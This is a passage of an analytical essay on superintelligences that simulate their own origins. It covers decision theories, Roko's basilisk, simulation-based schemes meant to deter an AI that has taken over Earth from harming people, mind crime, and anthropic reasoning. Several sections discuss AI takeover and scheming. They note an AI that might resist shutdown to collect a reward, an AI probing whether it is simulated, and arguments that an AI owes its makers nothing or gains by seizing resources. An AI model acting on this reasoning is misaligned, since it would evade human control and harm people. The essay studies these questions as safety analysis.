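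An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong goals does much better. If it misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.01, it can lose at most 2 units, however long it runs, because it never makes a change that looks worse by its own nearly correct standard. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that real agents may do better. They also assume that nobody can step in to correct the agent.

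A searcher could try to correct itself by storing its original goals and comparing each new version with them rather than with the previous version. This would reveal gradual drift as long as the stored goals stayed intact and the comparison was sound. After many rounds, however, the system making the comparison would be the product of all the earlier changes.

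## Decision theory: what simulating the past can and cannot change

The searcher can't change its own history by comparing itself with candidates from other histories. If its makers trained it on mathematics first, simulating a million laboratories that did the opposite won't change that. The simulations can change only what the searcher believes, and so what it does next.

That is enough for self-improvement, because the benefits of the searcher changing its own code are ordinary effects that come after the change. The searcher needs only causal decision theory, the most popular theory among decision theorists, under which an agent should choose the act whose effects it expects to be best. The earlier calculation, in which a perfect test of a missed design was worth 3 units, fits this theory without adjustment.

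A searcher needs a different decision theory only if it wants its choices to matter to people who have already made their own, or to agents it can never reach.

### Newcomb's problem and the lost coin toss

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor made its prediction yesterday, so the contents of the boxes are already fixed.

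A causal agent takes both boxes because its choice can't affect what is in them, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value given that the agent performs it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so an evidential agent takes one.

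Functional decision theory gives the same answer for a different reason. It treats the agent's choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has, in effect, already run. The agent picks the output that would be best if the procedure produced it everywhere it runs, including inside the predictor's model. In updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed, the agent picks a whole policy as if it hadn't yet learned anything about its situation.

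Updateless and evidential agents act differently in counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $100. Causal and evidential agents both refuse, because they know they have lost the toss and would gain nothing by paying. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

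| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one | Takes one |
| Counterfactual mugging, after losing the toss | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

People still disagree about whether it makes sense to pay. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024), Anthony DiGiovanni rejected updateless reasoning because he cares only about the real world. Dai found that position puzzling because someone who holds it would sometimes want to bind their later self, even though the later self knows more. Dai also wrote that he no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, though he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows.

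### Makers who predicted the system

The searcher's makers may have played the predictor's role. Suppose they would release the searcher only if they expected it to spend 10 of its eventual 100 units of resources on things they wanted. Years later it has the resources, and nobody can force it to spend any of them that way.

A causal searcher keeps all 100 units. So does an evidential one, because it already knows that its makers released it, and refusing to pay is no evidence that they didn't. An updateless searcher asks how each policy would have fared before the release. If the makers release a system that would pay with probability *a*, and one that wouldn't with probability *b*, paying is the better policy when

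90*a* > 100*b*.

If *a* is 60 per cent, an updateless searcher will give something up only if *b* is below 54 per cent. If the makers can barely tell the two kinds of system apart and release 58 per cent of the ones that wouldn't give anything up, even an updateless searcher keeps everything.

An origin simulation could help to estimate *a* and *b*. The searcher would reconstruct the release decision and replay it many times. In half the runs, the simulated makers would get a system that would keep its side of the bargain, and in the rest, one that wouldn't. The results may be bad for the makers. Critics of such bargains expect that a superintelligence looking back would find that its makers had only been guessing, because a system that intended to cheat would have done its best to look honest, and people who couldn't read its mind would have released it anyway. If the critics are right,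 a more accurate reconstruction would let the searcher decide more confidently that it owes nothing.

### Trade without contact

The same reasoning is the basis for acausal trade, in which two agents that can't communicate each do something the other wants, because each expects its own choice to correlate with the other's. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects even against an exact copy of itself, because it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own.

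Suppose an evidential agent thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability *r*. It expects 10*r* dollars from cooperating and *r* + 15(1 − *r*) dollars from defecting, so it cooperates when *r* is above 62.5 per cent. Their choices are linked because they reason alike, just as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum without any signal passing between them.

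A searcher that wants to trade with a distant superintelligence could estimate *r* from a sample of simulated origins. But the distant agent would have to study the searcher too, and if each waits to see what its simulation of the other decides, neither ever decides. They would need a shortcut, such as analysing part of the other's code instead of running it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, proposed an earlier theory of this kind, called timeless decision theory. He requires both players to follow the theory and to have common knowledge that they do. A searcher that has only sampled the kinds of minds likely to exist elsewhere knows much less than that about any particular mind.

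### Roko's basilisk

The most famous claim that a future AI would reach back to its makers is Roko's basilisk, named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. In popular versions, the AI simulates everyone who knew about it and didn't help to build it, and tortures the copies. The original is a post from July 2010 by a LessWrong user called Roko. It depends on these premises:

1. If things go well, the first superintelligence will be a single dominant system that pursues humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.
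2. That system would want to have come into existence as early and as safely as possible.
3. Its decision theory would let it carry out threats against people who made their choices before it existed.
4. People who had thought about the argument could predict the system well enough for its threats to affect them.

Roko concluded that the system might punish anyone who had known about existential risks but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. He meant this as an argument against building such a system, although many retellings present it as a reason to help build one.

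The obvious objection is that torturing the donors, or copies of them, can't cause the system to exist any sooner. By the time it exists, the donors have already given or kept their money, and torturing them uses up resources.

Yudkowsky accepts that this doesn't settle the matter for other decision theories, because a theory that allows cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma might also allow threats of this kind. An example on LessWrong has two agents, Alice and Bob, who will exist only later. Alice knows Bob's exact source code, which makes him reward her if she leaves him money and harm her if she doesn't. Since she can work out what Bob will do, his threat affects her before he exists.

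No human is in Alice's position, however. Suppose the system loses 1 unit of value by carrying out the punishment and gains 1,000 from an earlier start. Punishing is worthwhile only if being a system that really punishes raises the probability of the earlier start by more than 0.1 percentage points. People who have only heard the story behave the same way whether or not the system would punish them, so the increase is zero. Yudkowsky adds that a blackmailer would always prefer to have people believe the threat and then not carry it out. To rule that out, the victims would need very detailed knowledge of the blackmailer, which he thinks nobody on Earth could acquire even by trying.

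He also argues that a sensible agent would adopt a policy of accepting trades that benefit both sides and ignoring blackmail. A blackmailer would gain nothing by threatening such an agent. And a system that really pursued what people would want on reflection wouldn't torture them.

The basilisk's threat works only if the AI's makers simulated the AI in their own minds, however accurately the AI can simulate them. A searcher that replayed its origin would presumably see that they hadn't, and would have one more reason not to carry out the threat.

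The argument is notorious mainly because Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic from the site for several years. According to LessWrong, users rejected Roko's reasoning at the time, and the many outsiders who claim otherwise have offered no evidence except the ban. This is the site's account of a controversy about itself, but the objections to Roko's argument don't depend on it.

### The arithmetic of being a copy

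The people and machines inside a simulation face the reverse problem. A candidate may wonder whether it is an original or a copy, and that doubt could affect its behaviour even if it follows plain causal decision theory.

Suppose there are *N* simulated copies and one original. If none of them can tell which it is, and each gives every possibility equal weight, the chance of being the original is 1/(*N* + 1). Now let some act gain *g* for the original but cost a copy *l*, because the simulators disapprove. The expected value of the act is

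(*g* − *Nl*)/(*N* + 1),

so it isn't worth doing when *Nl* is greater than *g*. With 1,000 copies, an act that would gain the original 500 units is a mistake if it costs a copy just 1.

The losses have to matter by the AI's own standard. The end of a simulated world doesn't in itself matter to a paperclip maximiser, because simulated paperclips probably don't count. To influence the maximiser, the simulators have to offer or withhold something outside the simulation.

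The more serious difficulty is that the AI doesn't know what its simulators want. Let *s* be the share of copies whose simulators would penalise the act, and *t* the share whose simulators would reward it by the same amount. The AI should then refrain only if

(*s* − *t*)*Nl* > *g*.

If *N* is 1,000, *l* is 10 and *g* is 1, the difference between the shares has to be more than 0.01 percentage points, so the argument would still work if most simulators were indifferent. But it depends on the AI having some reason to think that *s* is larger than *t*. If the AI has no reason to think either is larger, the two possibilities cancel out, and it may as well do what it would have done anyway. If it thinks *t* is larger, the argument gives it a reason to do what its makers feared.

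### Anthropic capture and the alignment wager

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls his version anthropic capture. An EA Forum entry defines it as a method of control in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to act in ways its simulators will reward. The idea is older than the name, and the earliest mention Matolcsi knows of is a message Rolf Nelson posted to an online discussion group in 2007.

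As Habdank summarises it, Bostrom's argument concerns an AI that has easily satisfied goals and assigns a substantial probability to being in a simulation. In the formula, such goals make *g* small. An AI that wants to make 32 paperclips loses almost nothing by leaving the rest of the planet alone, so even a slight chance of displeasing a simulator could be enough reason to do so. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would give up a great deal by doing the same.

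The alignment wager extends the argument to almost every advanced AI. It is modeled on Pascal's wager, which holds that belief in God is a good bet because a believer has everything to gain and little to lose. According to the alignment wager, an AI can't rule out that it is in a simulation. If it is, betraying others makes the run less informative, so the simulator will replace the AI and leave it out of later runs. If it isn't, dealing honestly still benefits the AI, because other AIs will share what they learn with a partner they trust. The AI should therefore behave ethically in either case.

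Under the wager, simulators must value learning and prediction, since that is why anyone runs simulations. But a simulator can also learn from betrayal. A searcher that wants to know how often superintelligences turn hostile has to let some of them do so, and would spoil its results by rewarding the ones that behaved. Sceptics also point out that an AI could look at how people have fared in the simulation throughout history and conclude that their welfare isn't the simulation's purpose. It might even decide that humans are obstacles it is meant to overcome.

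The other half of the wager is no stronger, because trust benefits agents who meet repeatedly as rough equals, and an AI that has just taken over a planet has no equals there. If ethical behaviour benefited the AI in the real world anyway, the simulation argument would add little. The wager needs simulators where ordinary incentives fail, and in those cases it relies most on a guess about what the simulators want.

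### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi tries to replace this guess with an explicit offer. He proposes that if humanity builds a superintelligence that shares human values and goes on to settle much of the universe, humanity should simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. Whenever an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators would watch what it does.

The AI passes if it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves people otherwise unharmed, and changes its own code so that people can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people or starts testing its surroundings before changing its code, they stop it, and at best it gets a server to run on.

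An AI in the real world can't tell that it isn't a simulated copy. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet if it is the original and gains ten if it is a copy, so a single copy for each original would be enough to justify the deal. The sacrifice has to be small, because if the AI had to give up a billion planets for the same reward, the deal would require more than 100 million copies for each original.

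Humanity may have to offer the AI more than one planet, because protecting people could slow its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of range. Competition from expanding alien civilisations might raise the yearly loss to one hundred-millionth. Matolcsi thinks enough people would care about saving their friends and families for humanity to offer up to one ten-millionth of the reachable universe.

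Matolcsi is more careful than most about the moral status of threats. In his scheme, the AI is supposed to be glad that it existed even if it refuses the deal. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent accepts offers of this kind and ignores blackmail like the basilisk's. Matolcsi sees his scheme as a more intuitive form of acausal trade, in which people in worlds where things went well give up resources to save people in worlds where things went badly.

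On unknown simulators, he argues that the AI would ask who might want to simulate Earth at this particular moment. Humanity's descendants are an obvious answer, and he expects them to have at least as good a reason to run such a simulation as any unfriendly AI. He wrote the post partly as evidence for a future AI that some people really intend to make the payments. He admits that there could be too many other kinds of simulators for this to work, but considers it unlikely.

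The origin-simulation hypothesis makes that harder to believe. If superintelligences in general have reason to replay their own origins, unfriendly ones do too, and they would replay the moment when an AI takes over. One might want to see what the AI does when left alone, while another might adopt the candidate that seized the most resources. The first would only dilute Matolcsi's offer, but the second would give the AI a reason to seize resources.

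### Soares's case against the offer

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued against several schemes of this kind. He accepts that there may be copies of us in simulations, but sees no particular reason to expect their simulators to reward an AI for "being nice to the monkeys". When Matolcsi published his version, Soares replied that the argument depends on whether the worlds where humans or other kind civilisations survive have enough resources to outbid everyone else, not on the number of simulations.

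The arithmetic supports him on the first point, at least for an AI whose goals are proportional to its resources. Suppose humanity succeeds with probability *p* and then runs *N* simulations with a reward of ten planets each. For every 1 − *p* real takeovers, there are *pN* simulated ones, so sparing Earth is worthwhile when

10*pN* > 1 − *p*.

A million simulations with a reward of ten planets each are worth exactly as much to this AI as one simulation with a reward of ten million. Matolcsi accepts this, but doubts that the first AI to take over will reason this way. With *p* at 10 per cent, one simulation gives the AI a 10 per cent chance of being a copy, while a million simulations make it almost certain that it is one. Many people would refuse the first gamble and accept the second, and he thinks an early AI might do the same.

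Their deepest disagreement is over *p*. If the problem is in fact very hard, humanity fails in nearly all the histories that could follow from the present, even if someone who doesn't know how hard it is would give humanity an even chance. Survivors in the few remaining histories would have to give up stars to save the others. Soares, who thinks in terms of the many branches of quantum mechanics, suggests that success might be as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row. In that case *p* is 2<sup>−75</sup>, and the survivors would have to give up about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> stars to save one, which might be more than they have.

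Matolcsi finds this figure hard to believe over even a few years, given how many accidents could affect the outcome. If it were right, he adds, nobody's work on AI safety could matter much either. He also thinks a civilisation that split off from ours 200 years ago could rescue us, as long as it was similar enough to have had the same worries and made the same kind of plan. Soares agrees that 75 chance events could probably have made the difference 50 years ago, but says people from a branch that distant would have a vast number of other doomed populations to rescue and no special reason to choose ours. Matolcsi answers that there would also be many more surviving branches to share the burden.

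Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that the AI can run simulations too. Suppose humanity wins 1 per cent of the time and runs a million simulations when it does, an average of 10,000 per history. The AI wins the other 99 per cent of the time, so it can match that average by running about 10,100 simulations per win, in which young AIs that ignore human wishes do perfectly well. Matolcsi replied that running the simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards. Some people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that only wants more planets has no reason to give up that much for one.

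It is also unclear whether anyone can make the promise. Dai saw nothing people could do today to bind their descendants, who will be safe by then and may have better uses for the planets. Matolcsi intends to keep his word, but his proposal depends on a civilisation that contains at least some people like him. His argument gives an AI a reason for caution if it is uncertain, has modest goals and can't yet tell a simulation from reality. That is far from showing that a takeover would probably be survivable, and he doesn't claim that it would be safe.

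### Simulation Theology

Habdank instead deals with the simulators' unknown wishes by specifying what they want. His 2026 proposal, Simulation Theology, is a worldview for training AI systems. In it, our universe is a simulation whose creator uses human lives as training data for a mind that will later do useful work elsewhere, much as engineers train robots in virtual worlds. An AI built inside the simulation can't supply that data, and its existence ends when the simulation does. If it harmed people or took away their freedom, it would spoil the data and might lead the creator to end the simulation.

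He states the deterrent as an inequality. Let *p* now stand for the AI's confidence in the worldview, *q* for the probability that a harmful plan would lead the creator to intervene or end the run, *L* for the value the AI places on the run continuing, and *G* for what it would gain from the plan. The plan is irrational when

*pqL* > *G*.

If *p* is 5 per cent, *q* is 10 per cent and *L* is 1,000 units, the AI should reject any harmful plan that would gain it less than 5 units. Unlike Matolcsi's scheme, this argument doesn't depend on how many copies exist. But Habdank acknowledges that an AI that gives the story no credence has no reason to be deterred by it.

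Believing that the world is a simulation doesn't by itself make anyone kinder. Habdank cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that people who might be in a simulation should live more for today, try to be entertaining and care less about others. The effect depends on the simulation's supposed purpose, and Habdank openly chose the one that would make an AI protect people. He offers no evidence that this is the real purpose. He requires developers to tell the AI that the worldview is a construction, because deceiving it would be wrong and could backfire.

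Even given this purpose, the AI wouldn't know the creator's exact objective. Habdank answers that the AI can still be confident about what to avoid, because missing, corrupted or uniform data would ruin a training run whatever its objective. And since nobody inside the simulation can see the objective, neither the AI nor anyone else can claim the creator's permission to do harm.

That reasoning seems sound if one accepts the premise, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on that premise. The estimate of *q* is also a problem. Habdank says an AI can't know how much harm the creator will tolerate and should therefore do none. Yet he concedes that history contains much harm that didn't end the run, which an AI could just as well take as evidence that *q* is small.

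Habdank's worldview offers the AI no reward beyond the run's continuation. He explains that a larger prize, such as more resources, would give the AI a reason to resist being shut down before it could collect. This is a fair criticism of Matolcsi's offer of ten planets, which go only to an AI that has already taken over the world. Matolcsi tries to reduce the problem by promising at least as good a reward to any capable AI that chooses not to scheme and lets people correct its goals.

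Nobody has yet trained a model on Simulation Theology. Habdank proposes comparing the full worldview with versions that contain only the all-seeing observer, only a threat, or only a list of rules, and with an equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to behaviour. If the rules alone worked as well as the full worldview, the simulation would be unnecessary.

### When the searcher makes the copies

The same doubt could affect the searcher's decision about whether to run origin simulations. Suppose it plans to run *N* exact replays, each ending with a copy of itself that faces this same decision, and to delete every copy afterwards. All *N* + 1 systems are then in the same position. An evidential searcher would take deciding to go ahead as evidence that they all do, and so that it is probably one of the copies awaiting deletion, while deciding against it would be evidence that there are no copies.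 This argument is reconstructed from the formula above.

An evidential searcher that cared mainly about its own survival should therefore refuse, while a causal one would go ahead, because its choice can't turn it into a copy. But the decision theory makes no difference if the searcher cares about results in the outside world. A paperclip maximiser loses nothing if it turns out to be a copy and is deleted, as long as the original uses what the copy learned. A searcher that feared for itself could stop every replay before the copy reached the decision, which would also save computation.

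## The people inside the simulations

The replays would contain copies of the searcher, as well as engineers, their families and anyone else who might affect the outcome. If those people are conscious, the searcher creates their lives and then ends them.

Even the version of the search that needs the least computation would simulate a great many people. With 10,000 people at a time for a century, one run contains a million years of human life. Running each of the tree's 59,049 histories 100 times brings the total to about 5.9 trillion years. If 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, all human life so far comes to about 5 trillion years, slightly less than the search would contain. With eight billion people at a time, the search would contain nearly a million times as much human life as all of history. Sharing common pasts would reduce these totals to about a seventh.

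### Mind crime

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of harm mind crime. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, uses the term for an AI's mistreatment of morally relevant computations inside it. The guide's example is an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. An origin search would simulate and destroy whole societies in the same way.

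Yudkowsky describes several ways an AI could harm simulated people without intending cruelty. Its best way to predict people might be to run a model so detailed that the model is itself a person. It might also imagine alien civilisations in similar detail, or run and terminate huge numbers of conscious versions of itself while considering how to change its design. An origin search could therefore harm the candidate AIs as well as the simulated people who built them.

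He stresses that a model can be a person without being the same person it represents. A poor reconstruction of an engineer, with the wrong childhood and the wrong opinions, might suffer as much as an accurate one. The searcher's mistakes about the past therefore don't protect the simulated people.

Yudkowsky thinks the result could be orders of magnitude worse than all human tragedy so far, but he doesn't call it an astronomical disaster, because it would leave humanity's future intact. Sotala and Gloor (2017) use a different threshold in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, where they define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one that could bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. They count mind crime among the possible causes. An origin search would pose what the Center on Long-Term Risk's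 *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* calls an incidental s-risk, because the suffering would be an unintended consequence of pursuing a large goal.

An outcome can meet this definition even if most lives go well. Suppose 99 per cent of the life in the search with eight billion people is good and 1 per cent is hellish. The hellish part would still be more than 9,000 times all human life so far. Sotala and Gloor call this an astronomical suffering outcome. They use "net suffering outcome" for a time when more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones, and call it "pan-generational" if that is true when counting everyone who will ever live.

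People who agree on these numbers could still disagree about whether the search was wrong. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept the hellish lives as the price of 99 times as many good ones, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not. Sotala and Gloor also describe the view that being killed against one's wishes is bad, though never being created is not. On that view, the searcher wrongs people every time it stops a run, even though they feel nothing when it stops.

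Animals could make the total much larger. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might replay evolution to estimate whether it should expect to meet other civilisations. If 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, as Shulman and Bostrom assume, a billion simulated years would contain 10<sup>28</sup> years of insect life. That would add nothing to the total if insects feel nothing, but if a year of insect life mattered even a trillionth as much as a year of human life, a single replay would matter 2,000 times as much as all human life so far.

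Sotala and Gloor expect suffering in simulations to come mainly from indifference. An AI with no goal of avoiding suffering may create sentient simulations whenever they are useful, and one whose makers taught it to care only about humans might ignore the suffering of simulated animals. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* doubted that mind crime belongs with the other disasters in Bostrom's chapter, since it doesn't stop people outside the AI from carrying on as before. For the same reason, those people might never find out about it.

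### What the worry assumes about consciousness

The worry depends on three assumptions: that a computation can be conscious, that a useful model of a person is detailed enough to be conscious, and that such a model would suffer. Nobody knows whether any of these is true.

Sotala and Gloor point out that the simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more of them an indifferent AI is likely to create. If suffering requires something special, such as a particular kind of self-model, it may be rare among the minor programs inside an AI. That would be less reassuring about simulated people, because to predict how an engineer will react to losing her job, the searcher probably has to represent how she thinks about herself.

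*The Interests of Digital Minds* compares this uncertainty to a case in which two pest exterminators have sealed a building and then hear what might be knocking from inside. One isn't sure it was a person, and the other concludes that they may as well start pumping in the gas. Even a small chance of consciousness matters when the numbers are this large. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulated people are conscious, the smaller search contains an expected 59 billion years of conscious life, about as much as the world's current population lives through in seven years.

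### Could the searcher avoid the harm?

The searcher could use models too coarse to be people. Yudkowsky thinks an advanced AI might never simulate one exact person, because modeling a range of possible people at once could be more efficient. But he warns that such a model might still contain enough of the right computation to be conscious.

Coarser models would damage some kinds of search more than others. To estimate how often laboratories choose a given training order, the searcher may need only statistics on how laboratory staff make decisions. But finding designs that its makers missed requires simulated engineers who have original ideas, and a coarse model may leave out the thinking that produces those ideas.

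Yudkowsky has also proposed a nonperson predicate, a test that labels a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It can label many harmless programs "don't know", but it must never clear a program that is a person. A test that cleared nothing would be safe but useless, and it is difficult to design one that clears models good enough to predict people. The test can't approve every program of a seemingly harmless type, such as simulations of gravity, because a large enough gravitational system could encode a computer that runs a person. If the test blocks the obvious ways of modelling people, the most effective remaining method is unusually likely to produce a conscious model too.

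A mistake in the test would probably affect far more than one person. If the test wrongly cleared one kind of model, the searcher might use that kind for everyone in all 5.9 million runs.

The searcher couldn't safely begin by working out what consciousness is, either. Yudkowsky argues that an AI asked to predict what people would conclude after a thousand years of thinking about personhood is especially likely to simulate people in detail. The same problem affects the earlier idea of running the makers' moral reflection 100 times to see whether they reach the same values each time.

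The simulated people might instead be philosophical zombies, which behave like real people but experience nothing. Turchin and colleagues consider a version in which consciousness takes a lot of computation and has no practical use, so most simulators leave it out. This would be ideal for the searcher, because the simulated engineers would make the same decisions and nobody would suffer. But consciousness may be a side effect of the same computation that produces the behaviour, in which case the searcher couldn't leave it out. Nor could the searcher find out whether the simulated people were conscious by asking them, since a zombie would also insist that it was.

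The searcher could instead simulate people who can't suffer. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds motivated entirely by different degrees of bliss. But they also describe research suggesting that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away when afraid. An engineer who couldn't feel dread might never report a dangerous fault. Pearce's minds would avoid this problem if they reproduced such behaviour exactly, but nobody knows how to build them.

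A searcher that cares about the people it simulates has more options. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* suggests that simulated testing could be more ethical than ordinary testing if it reduces the participants' suffering or lets them consent. It could also reduce risks to the outside world, an important advantage when testing a superintelligence. Consent is difficult in a simulated history, though, because people who knew they were in a replay would act differently. The searcher would have to ask them beforehand and then remove the memory, and it would have to create them before it could ask.

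Storing people is easier. When a run finishes, the searcher could save everyone in it and later let them continue in a pleasant world. Giving 10,000 people another 50 years each would take half as much computation as the century they had already lived through. A planetary computer could do this for all 5.9 million runs in about a millionth of a second. But this wouldn't undo what they suffered before the run ended.

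To prevent that suffering, the searcher would have to stop the worst histories early, which could distort its results. Suppose that a fifth of histories contain a major war, and that hostile AIs emerge in half of those but in only a tenth of the rest. Hostile AIs would then emerge in 18 per cent of all histories, but a searcher that stopped every run at the outbreak of war would see them in only 10 per cent of the runs it completed. It might then be badly prepared for the superintelligences it meets. Losing the war histories matters less if the searcher only wants a better design, because the peaceful ones may produce enough good candidates.

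Some commenters on *Superintelligence 12* would tolerate a limited amount of mind crime if it happens only while a well-meaning AI is still immature. Yudkowsky disagrees because an efficient AI could do tremendous harm in that time. In the example above, it would need only two millionths of a second to simulate more human life than history has contained.

A searcher that is indifferent to suffering would have no reason to use any of these options unless they saved computation. If searchers that care about suffering limit their simulations and indifferent ones don't, most simulated people will live in simulations run by indifferent searchers.

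### Why are we alive now?

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* argued that anyone who dismisses mind crime could be dismissing harm to people like themselves. If there are 63 billion simulated people and seven billion real ones, and nobody can tell which they are, each of us has a 90 per cent chance of being simulated.

Most of the people in Tallinn's tree search live shortly before a superintelligence appears, as we seem to, so our timing is another clue that we might be simulated. The forum post *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* makes a stronger version of the argument for people who work on AI. In its thought experiment, you are a soul about to wake up as one of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Waking up as one of the first thousand to try to influence superintelligence would be very surprising, but much less so if simulators rerun those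 people especially often.

Let *S* be the hypothesis that one lives in a simulation, and *E* the observation that one is in this unusual position. Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*S*|*E*) = *P*(*E*|*S*)*P*(*S*) / [*P*(*E*|*S*)*P*(*S*) + *P*(*E*|not *S*)*P*(not *S*)].

Outside a simulation, the chance of being one of those thousand people is 1,000 in 100 billion, or 10<sup>−8</sup>. Suppose that one simulated person in a hundred is in that position, and that someone initially gives *S* a probability of 0.1 per cent. Finding themselves in that position should raise the probability to 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.00000001), or about 99.9 per cent.

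The calculation gives a different answer for someone who merely lives at the right time. About eight billion of the 100 billion people are alive now, so *P*(*E*|not *S*) is 8 per cent. Even if every simulated person lived in our period, a 0.1 per cent belief in *S* would rise only to about 1.2 per cent. But if 100 trillion real people will eventually live, our period contains only 0.008 per cent of them, and the same belief would rise to 93 per cent. The strength of the argument therefore depends mostly on which people are counted.

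The forum post relies on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which people should reason as if they were random members of their reference class, the group of people being counted. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) defends this assumption with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. Someone who receives an emerald without knowing which century it is should bet on the later one, because if every recipient did so, 5,000 would win and only three would lose.

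A different choice of reference class can reverse the conclusion. Pereira includes all conscious beings and weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it. If superintelligences were ever common and conscious, they would account for most experience, and it would be surprising to find ourselves with minds as small as ours. He concludes that we probably won't create them. In that case, no searchers descended from us would exist to run the simulations.

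Pereira's argument also creates a difficulty for Tallinn's. An origin search that runs to completion simulates candidates as well as people, and the candidates could take most of the computation. If they count as observers in proportion to the size of their minds, a typical observer in the search would be a superintelligence. The search would then explain why we live so close to the event only if it stopped before the candidates had done much thinking, or if they didn't belong in our reference class.

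### Tallinn's tree under two assumptions

The main alternative to SSA is the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives more weight to possible worlds that contain more observers one can't distinguish from oneself. If *N* is the number of such observers and *X* is any other fact about the world,

*P*<sub>SIA</sub>(*N* = *n*, *X* = *x*) is proportional to *n* × *P*(*N* = *n*, *X* = *x*).

SIA can support the simulation hypothesis without any clue about timing. Suppose someone gives a 0.1 per cent chance to a world with a million simulated copies of people like them, and 99.9 per cent to a world with only the originals. SIA multiplies the weight of the first world by 1,000,001, which raises its probability to about 99.9 per cent.

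But SIA gives less support to Tallinn's explanation than one might expect. Someone in his tree who knew nothing about their own period should expect to live near the end, because most of the people live there. We already know roughly which period we live in. Whether it is the last one before superintelligence is a different question and can have a different answer.

The table compares five possible worlds, each initially given a 20 per cent chance. It shows the number of simulated civilisations at each stage, where our stage is the fourth and each civilisation counts as one observer.

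| Possible world | Civilisations at each stage | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that ends at our stage | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 25% | 35% |
| The same tree with a further stage | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 25% | 17% |
| Eight separate histories | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 25% | 16% |
| Smaller tree with a further stage | 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 12.5% | 16% |
| Four separate histories | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 12.5% | 16% |

SIA doesn't favour any of the top three worlds over the others, because each contains eight civilisations like ours. Once *N* is known, the factor of *n* cancels out, and SIA provides no further evidence about how many people live at other stages. SSA favours Tallinn's tree, because our stage makes up a larger share of it (8 out of 15) than of any other world in the table.

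A supporter of SIA could reach the same figures as SSA by assigning lower prior probabilities to worlds with more civilisations, perhaps because simulators have limited computing power. The result would then depend mostly on these prior probabilities, which would also have to rule out some odd alternatives. A superintelligence might simulate only the last few years in detail and use statistics for everything earlier, which would give it many people like us for very little computation. We would still live in a simulation just before superintelligence, but not in Tallinn's tree. In the extreme case, a superintelligence might simulate only the reader, over and over. SIA would strongly favour this world if its prior probability didn't seem so low.

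Carlsmith (2022) argues in *A Stranger Priority* that SIA is nevertheless the better assumption. SIA's best-known problem is the presumptuous philosopher, who could be almost certain of one theory of the universe before any experiment, just because it implies a trillion times as many people as its rival. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting that result.

### Why aren't we closer to the end?

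Critics object that Tallinn's explanation places us too close to superintelligence. With three continuations at each branch point, about two thirds of simulated moments fall in the last segment. If the searcher branched once a second until superintelligence arrived, we should therefore expect to be about a second away from it.

The objection is strong even if branching is much slower. With one branch point a year, only about one moment in 59,000 would fall ten or more years before the end, but with one every ten years, a third would. So unless superintelligence is very near, our position is evidence against a complete tree with frequent branching.

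A searcher that wants to improve itself might not build such a tree. It would have more reason to vary a few influential decisions, some of them decades earlier. It might also run random histories from the beginning, and then every century could get a similar share of the computation. That would remove the objection, but the more evenly a search spreads its computation over history, the less it helps explain why we are alive now, near the end.

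### Everyone's position looks special

Commenters gave the most direct reply to the forum post, pointing out that every life contains something extremely improbable. Someone called Alex could ask how likely it was that he would be named Alex, but he would learn nothing about simulations from the answer. One commenter added that nearly everyone who wants to change the world thinks they can take part in its most important event.

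Being called Alex is about as likely inside a simulation as outside one, so by Bayes' rule the name doesn't change the probability of being in one. According to the post, involvement with AI is different, because someone looking at the world from outside would notice who influenced its most consequential event but not who was named Alex.

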